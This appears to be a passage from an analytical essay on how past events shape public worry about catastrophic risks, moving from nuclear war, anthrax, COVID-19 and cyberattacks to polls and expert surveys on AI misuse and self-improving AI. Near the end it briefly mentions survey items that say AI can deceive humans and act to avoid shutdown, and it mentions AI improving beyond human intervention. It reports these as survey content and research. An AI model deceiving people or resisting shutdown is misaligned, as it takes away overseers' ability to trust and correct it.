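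In polls that Powell collected, 51% of respondents said in June 1983 that they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. By late September, three weeks after a Soviet jet shot down a Korean airliner, the figure was 59%. Between then and early December, people saw *The Day After* and read the astronomer Carl Sagan's warning, in a magazine with 80 million readers, that smoke from burning cities could bring on a "nuclear winter", but the figure rose only to 60%. Powell suggests that worry had reached a saturation point. The share who named nuclear war as the country's main concern had more room to move. It was 18% in a survey that December, twice the average for the year, but 52% named the economy.

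### Whether the film needed Hiroshima

Campaigners still cite *The Day After* as proof that a story can rouse people about an abstract danger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages about AI, advises against leading with human extinction, partly because people have no experience to relate it to. It argues that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people had lived through the Second World War, when bombing burned down cities across Europe and Asia. In the paper's view, the film could draw on those memories in a way that a film about an AI takeover could not.

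If the film affected viewers because they personally remembered the war, it should have affected older viewers most. Around half of American adults in 1983 were too young to remember the war, and enemy bombers had never attacked the cities of the US mainland. Fiske reports that the young and the politically inexperienced were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from the film. This is the opposite of what we would expect if personal memory explained the response, though it isn't conclusive, since older people may have had less to learn.

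People's mental images of nuclear war don't fit the argument well either. When researchers asked Americans to describe a nuclear war, the answers had about twice as much abstract content as concrete content and focused more on ruined buildings than on injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talk almost entirely about human suffering. One respondent did say "Hiroshima", but only as a word in a list with death, destruction and chaos. The documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* had much the same effects on viewers in 1970 as the fictional film had in 1983. It made them more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy preferences.

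A film can also affect people's sense of risk when nobody has lived through anything like its plot. In 2004 the researcher Anthony Leiserowitz ran national surveys before and after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which the climate collapses within days. He told The State of SIE that the film significantly changed how viewers judged the risks of climate change. Viewers had chosen to buy a ticket, though, and were already familiar with storms and floods.

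A narrower version of the argument by Trippenbach and colleagues still holds. Hiroshima had already shown that nuclear weapons worked. People in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. The film therefore didn't have to persuade its audience that such a war could happen, only show them what would follow. A film about self-improving AI has to do both, and the evidence from 1983 concerns only the second.

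### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The letters are a closer precedent for biological misuse than the Tokyo subway attack, because the weapon was a living organism. But anthrax does not spread from person to person as a pandemic disease does. The man the FBI blamed was also an expert, so the case is a poor guide to what a novice could do with AI's help.

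Most Americans took the 2001 anthrax attacks seriously as a national problem but did not expect to become victims themselves. Gallup polled Americans from 19 to 21 October, about two weeks after officials announced the first case. Of those polled, 52% thought the letters were the start of a sustained campaign, but only 34% were worried that they or their family would be exposed, and 20% thought exposure likely (Moore, 2001, *Most Americans Not Personally Worried About Anthrax*). The wording of the question made a large difference. In a mid-October poll, 65% were worried about anthrax in the mail system in general (Government Executive, 2001, *Americans satisfied with government response to anthrax threat*).

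Blendon, Benson and colleagues (2001), in *Public Response to the Anthrax Threats*, asked people at the end of October what they expected to happen to them or their close family within a year. Catching anthrax seemed likely to 14%, a car accident to 41% and flu to 73%. These answers at least put the dangers in the right order, even though anthrax was the most vivid of the three and was all over the news. An account based only on how easily examples come to mind would have predicted a higher figure for anthrax. Blendon and colleagues thought that confidence in medicine helped to keep people calm, since 78% expected to survive the inhaled form with treatment. (Of the 11 people who caught that form in 2001, five died.)

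Most of the precautions people took against the threat were cheap and sensible. In the same survey, 57% of households had taken at least one precaution. The most common was opening the mail more carefully, at 37%, and 25% kept emergency supplies of food, water or clothing. Only 5% had obtained antibiotics, and 1% had bought a gas mask or protective clothing.

Alarm about terrorism in general faded quickly. In early October 2001, the share of people who told Gallup they were worried about it exceeded the share who were not worried at all by 45 points. By late November, the gap was 5 points. Another Gallup report from that November found that people still saw terrorism as a serious threat to the country, so their fear of being personally affected had faded. Worry about anthrax was never very high, but it fell more slowly. It was 34% in October, 33% in late November and 27% the following September,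 according to Gallup's *West Nile Virus Stirs More Public Fear Than Anthrax* (2002).

The letters may also have made people afraid of smallpox, which nobody had used. In a Time/CNN poll of November 2001, described in the same Gallup report, 49% were worried that they or a relative would contract anthrax and 46% that they would contract smallpox, although smallpox no longer existed outside laboratories. Officials were talking about smallpox at the time, so people may have been responding to the warnings as much as to the letters. But if they were reasoning from the letters, one small attack was enough to make them worry about a different and much larger one.

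### COVID-19

Almost everyone alive experienced the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, 79% of Americans called the spread of infectious disease a major threat to the country, according to a Pew survey reported by MeriTalk. That was 27 points more than during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Two years later, Pew Research Center (2022) found that the figure had fallen to 57%, only about five points above the Ebola level.

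The share of people calling disease a major threat also fell elsewhere. Across nine advanced economies, it dropped from 74% in 2020 to 61% in 2022 and 50% in 2025, according to Pew figures quoted by the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. Poushter, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *Spread of infectious diseases as a threat*, report that in Germany it fell from 55% in 2020 to 28% in 2025. In nine middle-income countries, a median of 85% still called disease a major threat in 2025, against 53% in richer ones. Even the largest shared experience of disease in a century did not settle people's judgement permanently, and how far concern faded may depend on what other disease risks people face where they live.

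A natural pandemic could also be a precedent for a deliberate one, since it shows how fast a disease can spread and how badly governments can cope. Chapman University in California asks about both in its survey of Americans' fears. The 2019 figures come from Sheth (2019), in *America's Top Fears 2019*, and the later ones from the university's *Chapman Survey of American Fears 2020/21 and 2022 Compared* (2022). The university ran the 2020/21 survey around New Year 2021, according to the blog Demo Memo (2021). The table shows the percentage of people who were afraid or very afraid.

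| Fear | July 2019 | Winter 2020–21 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic or major epidemic | 42.8 | 55.8 | 42.4 |
| Biological warfare | 46.6 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Cyber-terrorism | 59.2 | 51.0 | 49.3 |
| A terrorist attack | 51.4 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Identity theft | 50.0 | 43.8 | 45.1 |

Fear of a pandemic rose by 13 points and then fell back to its starting level. The wording may explain part of the fall, because the 2022 survey asked about a "new" pandemic, while people in the winter of 2020–21 could answer with the current one in mind. Fear of biological warfare rose by less than three points between the first two surveys, which could be due to chance in samples of about 1,000. But many other fears fell over the same months, so the rise may be more meaningful than its size suggests.

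By April 2022, fear of biological warfare had risen about five points since 2019, and the increase lasted. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* reports that 52.3% of Americans feared biological warfare in 2025, and 45.2% feared a new pandemic. But Russia had invaded Ukraine weeks before the 2022 survey, and fear of North Korea using nuclear weapons had risen eight points since the previous survey. War explains a growing fear of weapons at least as well as COVID-19 does.

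The pandemic appears to have been a weak precedent for an attack. People had seen a disease spread, but they had not seen anyone decide to cause an outbreak, make the pathogen and release it. But in a Pew survey of March 2020, 23% of Americans believed that scientists had created the virus on purpose in a laboratory. US intelligence agencies have since agreed that nobody developed it as a weapon, though they disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory accident. COVID-19 is a closer precedent for people who believe it was man-made than for everyone else, which makes any average of public opinion hard to interpret.

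The pandemic also let researchers test whether people can learn to recognise exponential growth while it is happening. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans in late March 2020, when case numbers were multiplying. In the first, participants saw the growth of the previous days as closer to a straight line than it was, and conservatives did so more than liberals. In the other two, participants who were instructed to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing more than the others did.

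The 2020 results are more encouraging than those of the 1975 experiments, in which explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, perhaps because participants in 2020 were judging something real, with new figures every day. The studies measured opinions straight after the instruction, so they can't show how long the correction lasted or whether anyone stayed at home because of it. AI progress, unlike the spread of the virus that month, also has no agreed curve to correct people towards.

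### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Long before AI could find software flaws, American officials and security writers warned of a cyberattack as sudden and destructive as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The security writer Winn Schwartau used the comparison before Congress in 1991. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the defence secretary, spoke of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. They took their example from another kind of war because computing had no precedent for such an attack.

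The attacks that followed were serious, but none matched that description. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the shipping group Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days, and filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up.

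The polls show little sign of these events. In the Chapman survey, fear of cyber-terrorism was 52.5% in 2018, the year after WannaCry and NotPetya, and rose to 59.2% in 2019 without a new attack on that scale. It fell from 51.0% to 49.3% between the last two columns of the table, which span the Colonial Pipeline attack. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) reports that it was back up to 58.3%. Pew found almost no change in concern about cyberattacks from other countries, which 72% of Americans called a major threat in March 2020 and 71% in March 2022.

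Neither series can rule out a brief effect, because nobody asked these questions in the weeks around the pipeline attack. Chapman University's *Political corruption, illness and the threat of nuclear attack from Russia* (2022) dates its survey to 5–15 April 2022, 11 months after the attack. Pew's wording also fits the case poorly, since the attackers were a criminal gang and not a government. Fear of the electrical grid collapsing rose by eight points between the two Chapman surveys, but it had been just as common in 2019, so the rise is weak evidence that people learned something about infrastructure from the attack.

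People were concerned about cyberattacks even though the figures stayed flat. A 2021 poll by the Pearson Institute and the Associated Press-NORC Center, months after the pipeline attack, found that about nine in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about hacks involving their personal information, financial institutions, government agencies or certain utilities. Suderman's *Cyberattacks concerning to most in US* reports that about two-thirds were very or extremely concerned. Roughly three-quarters saw the Chinese and Russian governments as major threats to the US government's cybersecurity. Respondents expressed this concern when asked about it, not unprompted, and it covers everything from a stolen password to a power cut. With nine in ten already concerned, another incident could raise that share only slightly.

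Between 2013 and 2016, Michael Gross, Daphna Canetti and Dana Vashdi ran three studies in Israel, each with roughly 1,000 people, and showed some of them video clips of simulated cyberattacks. In some clips the attack killed people, and in others it only cost money. At least in the short term, both kinds caused stress and anxiety, made the risk seem greater and increased support for internet surveillance and military retaliation. However, the clips were made to look like attacks on the participants' own country, while most real incidents reach people as news about somebody else's computers.

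Miguel Gomez and Christopher Whyte (2021), in *Breaking the Myth of Cyber Doom*, used experiments to question whether the public reacts to cyber incidents with the dread that talk of a digital Pearl Harbor implies. They found that after repeated incidents, people can come to treat the threat as an ordinary part of life. This is compatible with the Israeli results, because an early attack can frighten people even if later ones do not. It also fits the flat polls, although those could be flat because few people noticed the attacks.

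It is partly reasonable for people to treat hacks as normal. Someone who has seen many hacks, and seen the hospital reopen or the fuel return each time, has good evidence about ordinary hacks but poor evidence about a much larger one, as with the floods that Robert Kates studied. If Slovic is right that accidents act as signals, even a small attack could stop people from treating hacks as normal, provided it did something they had thought impossible.

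### Distance, duration and habit

People's worry seems to have depended more on how close they were to an event than on how vivid it was. In October 2001 the whole country saw the same pictures of investigators in protective suits. In the survey by Blendon and colleagues, 56% of people in postal workers' households were worried about catching anthrax from the mail, against 25% of the general public. (Only about 3% of the sample lived in such households, so the 56% is imprecise.) In a follow-up poll by the Harvard School of Public Health, 26% of people in the Washington area whom the incidents had affected thought that they or a close relative would probably catch anthrax, compared with 9% nationally. Worry about West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread, followed a similar pattern in 2002. In the West, where there had been one case, 33% were worried, compared with 63% in the South.

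Concern also tended to last about as long as the event stayed present in people's lives, which was a few weeks for a film and a few years for a pandemic that closed schools and kept returning. Cyberattacks are an exception because they never stop, so people have no particular moment at which to revise their opinion. This may also be why concern about them stays high even though no single attack has much lasting effect on it.

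Past events seem to affect how people judge a new danger least when its cause is different. A letter attack with one germ may have made an attack with another seem possible, but a pandemic that most people saw as natural did much less to make a deliberate one seem possible. If this holds for AI, a hack by a person using AI would affect how people judge cyber misuse more than how they judge biological misuse, and neither kind of misuse would much affect how they judge AI that improves itself. This is a guess worth testing, since it rests on only two cases and on polls with different questions.

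Up to 2021, the public had no real event by which to judge self-improving AI. Its reference points for losing control of AI came from films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*, and Trippenbach and colleagues worry that these lead people to put the danger in the same category as killer robots and superhero villains. Such films also show little of the self-improvement itself. *Terminator 2* (1991) is mostly a chase, and a character explains in less than a minute that the military's computer system began to learn at a geometric rate and became self-aware within weeks.

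## 2018 to 2025: what surveys found about AI risk in general and about each threat

Early surveys treated AI as one danger among many. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported what 2,000 American adults thought in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. Each person considered a random five from a list of 15 global risks, meaning events that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. They estimated the chance that each would happen within ten years and rated how bad it would be. The table gives the percentages for six of the risks, added up from the detailed results in GovAI's *Appendix B*. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey.)

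| Risk | More than 60% likely within ten years | Severe or catastrophic if it happened | Didn't know how bad it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major natural disasters | 63 | 64 | 7 |
| Large-scale cyber attacks | 62 | 61 | 12 |
| Rapid spread of infectious diseases | 35 | 53 | 12 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 33 | 69 | 10 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 28 | 35 | 15 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 26 | 37 | 16 |

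About 600 people judged each of these risks, so a gap of less than about six points could be due to chance, but several gaps are much larger. People took cyber attacks about as seriously as earthquakes and tsunamis. AI and synthetic biology (the redesign of living things, for example by genetic engineering) had the lowest figures of the 15 risks for both likelihood and severity.

The wording of the items may explain part of this gap. The item on cyber attacks described an event that damages economies and destroys trust in the internet. The item on AI mentioned only "intended or unintended consequences" that cause widespread harm, so people had to think of the event themselves. Precedent may also have contributed, since WannaCry and NotPetya had struck a year earlier and nobody could recall a disaster that AI or synthetic biology had caused.

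Another part of the same survey supports this reading. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about 13 problems that AI might cause, and people rated AI-assisted cyber attacks among the four most important and most likely to affect large numbers of people. The same sample put "harmful consequences of AI" at the bottom of the other list. The two lists aren't fully comparable, since the list of 13 contained only AI problems and did not require that a problem harm a tenth of the world's people.

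The word "important" was also ambiguous. People rated AI that acts against its users' values, for example by physically hurting someone, as more important than a failure of military or infrastructure AI that kills a tenth of humanity. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people gave lower ratings to risks they thought were unlikely.

The likelihood percentages are not reliable forecasts. If the risks were independent, the average answers would imply that about eight of the 15 would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have tended to choose the middle of the scale, a 40–60% chance. The ranking of the risks is more informative than the percentages, although a low-ranked risk isn't necessarily unlikely. Only about a third of people thought a rapid spread of disease was more than 60% likely within ten years, and COVID-19 appeared 18 months after the survey.

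People also had different things in mind when they heard "AI". When Zhang and Dafoe asked which technologies use it, 64% chose social robots and only 36% chose Google Search, so some people who were worried about AI in 2018 may have been thinking of robots. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* calls AI a varied and shifting concept, which makes surveys from different years hard to compare.

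### How the question changes the answer

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. An estimated 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Climate change and an asteroid impact also ranked above AI.

A question like this counts only each person's top choice, so someone who gives nuclear war a 20% chance of ending humanity and AI a 19% chance adds nothing to AI's score. When Rethink Priorities asked about AI by itself, many more people took seriously the possibility that it could end humanity.

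In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain an open question about which three things were most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and 9% named AI or robots. The table shows these results alongside earlier YouGov polls.

| Survey | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, 2023 | Say how concerned they were that AI might end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
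| YouGov, US, 2023 | Say how likely AI was to cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Say how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% a fair amount or more |
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Say how likely AI was to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Choose up to three causes of extinction from a list | 17% chose AI |
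| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Say how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Write down three causes of extinction | 9% named AI |
| Rethink Priorities, US, 2023 | Choose the single most likely cause from a list | 4% chose AI |

The figures in this table could support the claim that almost half of Americans fear extinction by AI or that almost none do. They differ mostly because the surveys asked people different things. Setting a time limit in the question lowers the figure because it excludes the distant future. Asking whether people are "concerned" raises it because, as Rethink Priorities points out, they can use the word to mean that an outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they worry about it a lot. When asked about their daily lives, 72% of Americans said they worried about AI's negative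 effects only a little or not at all.

The two British surveys are the best evidence on whether AI comes to mind without prompting. More people named climate change (58% against 38%) and pandemics (37% against 29%) in the open question than chose them from YouGov's list. This is to be expected, because nearly everyone filled in all three spaces in the open question, while YouGov's respondents chose about two items on average. But only 9% named AI in the open question, compared with 17% who chose it from YouGov's list. Some people therefore seem to find extinction by AI believable when a pollster suggests it, but don't think of it themselves.

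This fits the availability heuristic, but Rethink Priorities suggests that people may instead think of AI and leave it out for fear of looking silly. Its American survey contains an indirect test of this. On average, people guessed that 18% of the population thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, twice the share who said so themselves. Some may have been hiding their own view, or people may just have been bad at guessing what others think.

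The way a survey describes AI can affect the answers as much as the question format does. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI to Americans as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities found 48% three months later. Monmouth's description may have made people think of hostile machines. But the surveys also offered different answer options and recruited people differently, so the description can't explain all of the 39-point gap.

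Some results barely change when the question is worded differently. Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management, and more than eight in ten agreed whichever version they saw. In 2023, support for a pause on some AI research was between 58% and 61% in three versions of YouGov's question, one of which included a statement of opposition. Rethink Priorities used more neutral wording and still found 51% in favour and 25% against. People's views on how to handle AI may depend less on question wording than their expectations of how it will affect them do.

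### Low on the list, but part of everything else

By 2025 far more people had used AI, but it still ranked low as a problem in its own right. That June, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that people saw the use of AI as a smaller problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

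The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) argued that AI was about to become a mainstream concern because people expected it to make almost everything they cared about worse. In its survey, 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But the survey prompted these answers, and a person who worries about unemployment and agrees that AI will add to it may still think of the problem as unemployment rather than AI.

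Rethink Priorities had found a similar pattern in 2023. Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good worried about it more, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. One explanation it gives is that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity. Another is that "more harm than good" covers every bad thing AI could do, including extinction, so expecting it would predict worry better in any case.

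Misuse is among the reasons Americans give in their own words for distrusting AI. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which polled more than 10,000 people between April and August, found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons were that it gives inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it and that nobody controls or regulates it enough. "Bad actors" could mean a teenager who fakes photographs of a classmate or a state that attacks a power grid, so questions about particular threats ought to be more informative.

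### Cyber misuse

Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* gives the most direct figure on cyberattacks. The polling company asked 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025 how concerned they were about several AI issues, and 85% were at least somewhat concerned about "cyberattacks with AI". Another 9% were not concerned at all, and 6% were unfamiliar with the topic.

The 85% is partly a result of the answer options. People could say they were extremely, very or somewhat concerned, but the only option for those who weren't concerned was "not at all". Someone who had hardly thought about the subject would probably have picked "somewhat", the answer 27% gave. Counting only those who were very or extremely concerned gives 58%.

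This is no higher than concern about hacking was before ChatGPT was released. In the 2021 poll by the Pearson Institute and the Associated Press-NORC Center, which did not mention AI, the corresponding figures were about nine in ten and two-thirds. The two polls used different wording and samples, so they can't rule out that AI made a difference, but they provide no evidence that adding AI to a familiar danger made it more frightening.

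The poll mentioned earlier, on whether foreign governments would use AI to attack the US, came from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank on technology and national security. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87% of Americans thought such an attack was likely, with 43% saying very likely and 44% somewhat likely.

In the same survey, only 41% thought that advances in AI would make national security risks worse, while 37% thought AI would make them better, which makes the 87% look less alarming. At least some of those who expected an attack must have thought that AI would reduce the danger overall or leave it unchanged. They may have imagined attacks that do little damage, or thought that AI would also strengthen defence, a question that the *International AI Safety Report* left open.

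The survey also shows how much a single condition can change an answer. When Gallup asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons, 39% were in favour and 48% against. When it asked respondents to assume that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against.

Neither Verasight's question nor Gallup's shows whether people who worry about AI and cyberattacks are thinking of theft from their bank accounts or of a city losing power, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In 2023 the UK's Office for National Statistics gave people a list of ways in which AI could harm people's lives. Cybercrime was one of the three most common choices, alongside disinformation and the use of personal data without consent, and worse customer service came fourth. This looks like a ranking of everyday troubles, so respondents probably took cybercrime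 to mean fraud. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that scams came up among the people they call World Guardians, who tend to worry more about society than about themselves.

On the other hand, more Americans feared cyber-terrorism than identity theft in all three of the Chapman surveys from 2019 to 2022 described earlier. So a large attack can frighten more people than a personal one when a survey lists them separately. However, neither item mentioned AI, and the word "terrorism" is frightening by itself.

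In 2018, Americans also thought all but two of Zhang and Dafoe's 13 AI problems were more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States. The exceptions were data privacy and the safety of self-driving cars. Most of the other gaps were small, but they suggest that people can rate AI-assisted cyber attacks as likely without expecting to be victims, as most Americans did with the anthrax letters.

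### Biological misuse

People in the five countries covered by the Seismic survey expected AI to do the most good in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention", according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many experts regard this as one of the areas where AI could do the most damage.

The phrase covers both biosecurity, which includes stopping people from making or releasing dangerous pathogens, and pandemic prevention, which suggests vaccines and early detection. A reader who commented on the post argued that most people probably had the next COVID-19 in mind and expected AI to help with it, much as they expected it to help with healthcare. People had recently seen technology end a pandemic, with scientists developing vaccines in under a year, but they had no example of AI starting one.

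A Swedish follow-up from March 2026, Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026) ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse"), asked 2,013 people how they expected AI to change each area within five years, and scored each area by subtracting the share who answered "worse" from the share who answered "better". The 2025 survey probably used the same question. If so, people were judging AI's overall effect on an area, and someone who expected both faster vaccines and a small chance of a man-made plague could still answer "better".

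"Pandemic prevention" also names something good, whereas most of the areas in the Swedish survey are problems, such as war, crime and disinformation. People may find it easier to imagine AI improving prevention than improving crime. This can't be the whole explanation, because "cybersecurity" also names something good, and Swedish women expected AI to make it worse. People know plenty of examples of technology being used against security, through hacking, but have no such examples for biology. This is the clearest hint in these surveys that precedent affects whether people expect AI to make things better or worse.

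Richer people were even more hopeful about biosecurity, which the forum post calls surprising because they might have heard more of the warnings. But Trippenbach and colleagues report that richer people in the survey were more optimistic about AI in general, so the pattern may have nothing to do with biology. The reader's comment adds that people rated biosecurity and pandemics as less of a problem today than anything else on the list except AI itself. Many may have answered the question without thinking much about it.

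People answer very differently when a question puts the danger first. In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 US adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

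The 63% is also a poor measure of concern about biological weapons. People would have to agree if they thought AI could help a blackmailer but not a bioterrorist, or if they thought every item on the list was possible but very unlikely. Because the question was only about what "could" happen, the more surprising result is perhaps that over a third of people did not agree.

The two results are compatible because one question is about AI's net effect and prompts people to think of medicine, while the other lists weapons and is about whether any danger is possible. Neither question is specifically about the case that worries AI developers, in which a chatbot helps someone make a pathogen. The 2018 survey did not cover that case separately either, but respondents thought weapons of mass destruction and infectious diseases would do far more harm than synthetic biology, which could be used to turn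 diseases into weapons.

### Self-improvement

None of the surveys described so far included a question about self-improving AI, although several included questions about very capable AI. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of this by 2028. Twelve percent thought the effects of such machines would be extremely bad and could lead to human extinction, and 5% thought they would be extremely good. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. These questions concern how capable AI will become, and a person could expect very capable AI while imagining that human engineers would develop it.

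An exception is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it that autumn. Respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled humans across many tasks, and "Superhuman AI", which can design even better AI systems. They then judged whether various risks were good reasons not to develop each kind.

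For Expert-level AI, 59% thought that "systems improving without human permission" was a good reason not to develop it, and 24% thought it was a bad one. For Superhuman AI, 64% thought the same of "systems improving beyond human intervention", and 22% disagreed. So most people objected to self-improvement when someone described it to them. But both items also describe humans losing control, and people may have been objecting to that. Neither item mentions speed, which distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary progress.

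People also gave much the same answer to every risk on the two lists. The six figures ranged from 59% to 64% for Expert-level AI and from 61% to 66% for Superhuman AI. Mass unemployment, which has many precedents, scored 61%, and human extinction, which has none, scored 66%. If people needed a precedent to express concern, these figures should have been much further apart. In the British survey with the open question, however, people named AI less often than more familiar risks. Precedent may therefore affect whether people think of a risk more than whether they express concern about it.

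Another possible explanation is that people disliked the idea of Superhuman AI and may have approved of every reason against it without weighing each one. The scale was also confusing, because it takes some thought to work out what calling a risk a "bad reason not to develop" the technology means.

The survey contains one direct test of belief in rapid self-improvement. Respondents read a description of Superhuman AI in which, according to many AI researchers, it could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks, because AI systems could speed up their own improvement. Few respondents thought the step would be quick, and they expected Superhuman AI to take much longer to arrive. We would expect this result from the experiments on exponential growth, but it doesn't prove a bias. Researchers disagree about whether the step would be fast, and sceptical respondents might simply have noticed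 that the description gave only one side.

Bryson Gillette also tested people on what AI can already do and found that those who scored well were more worried. Of the high scorers, 75% saw improvement beyond human intervention as a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the low scorers. However, the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone inclined to believe the worst of AI would get those questions right, so the score partly measures worry as well as knowledge. The result therefore does not establish that learning about AI makes people more cautious.

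People who described themselves as knowing a lot about AI were less cautious, and 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development. The relationship between knowledge and concern depends on whether pollsters assess respondents' knowledge or respondents rate their own.

### What experts say when they answer similar questions

Two large surveys of experts seem to contradict each other. In one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks in late 2025. The researchers, led from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds.

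The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. They gave 21.5% to "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI that can deceive people, help design weapons or develop further AI. Both estimates stayed above 10% even if the world took practical precautions. The other three risks with the highest expected severity were power centralisation, false information and competition between AI developers.

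A "catastrophic" outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms, so it did not have to kill anyone. A cyberattack ten times as expensive as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold. The category also combines cyber weapons with biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous ones, so the 21% can't be divided between cyber misuse and biological misuse. The Bullfinch question about weapons and blackmail has the same problem.

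The scale may also have raised the numbers. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea who divided it evenly would put 20% on the top level, which is close to what the panel gave the two most dangerous risks. The ratings still carry some information, because the panel gave other risks lower figures and explained its reasons. But it gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 85% or more. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but the total is still a reason not to take each number literally, as it was with the public's numbers in 2018.

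In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 people who had published AI research, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, about 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and that public debate gives too much space to extinction.

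The answers support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The question asked for only one answer, like the one in which 4% of Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. Another 4% of the researchers named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under control, which overlaps with existential risk. Only about 5% of the researchers invited completed the survey, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

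Much of the contradiction between the two surveys therefore comes from their design. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how bad each risk on a list could get, which favours rare disasters. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question about what was on their minds, and that format favours things they have seen. The panels also differed, and the researchers answered more than a year before the Delphi experts did.

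Researchers who were given the list of harms from the Office for National Statistics survey chose the same top three as the British public, including cybercrime. The two groups disagreed mainly about benefits. Among researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public, and over a third of the public thought AI could not improve people's lives at all.

The public's estimates of extinction risk can be higher than specialists'. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance at roughly 3% this century. People are poor at putting numbers on unfamiliar events, so the 15% deserves little trust. Still, it suggests that people don't think a catastrophe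 is impossible, so such a belief is unlikely to explain why AI ranks low among the public's worries.

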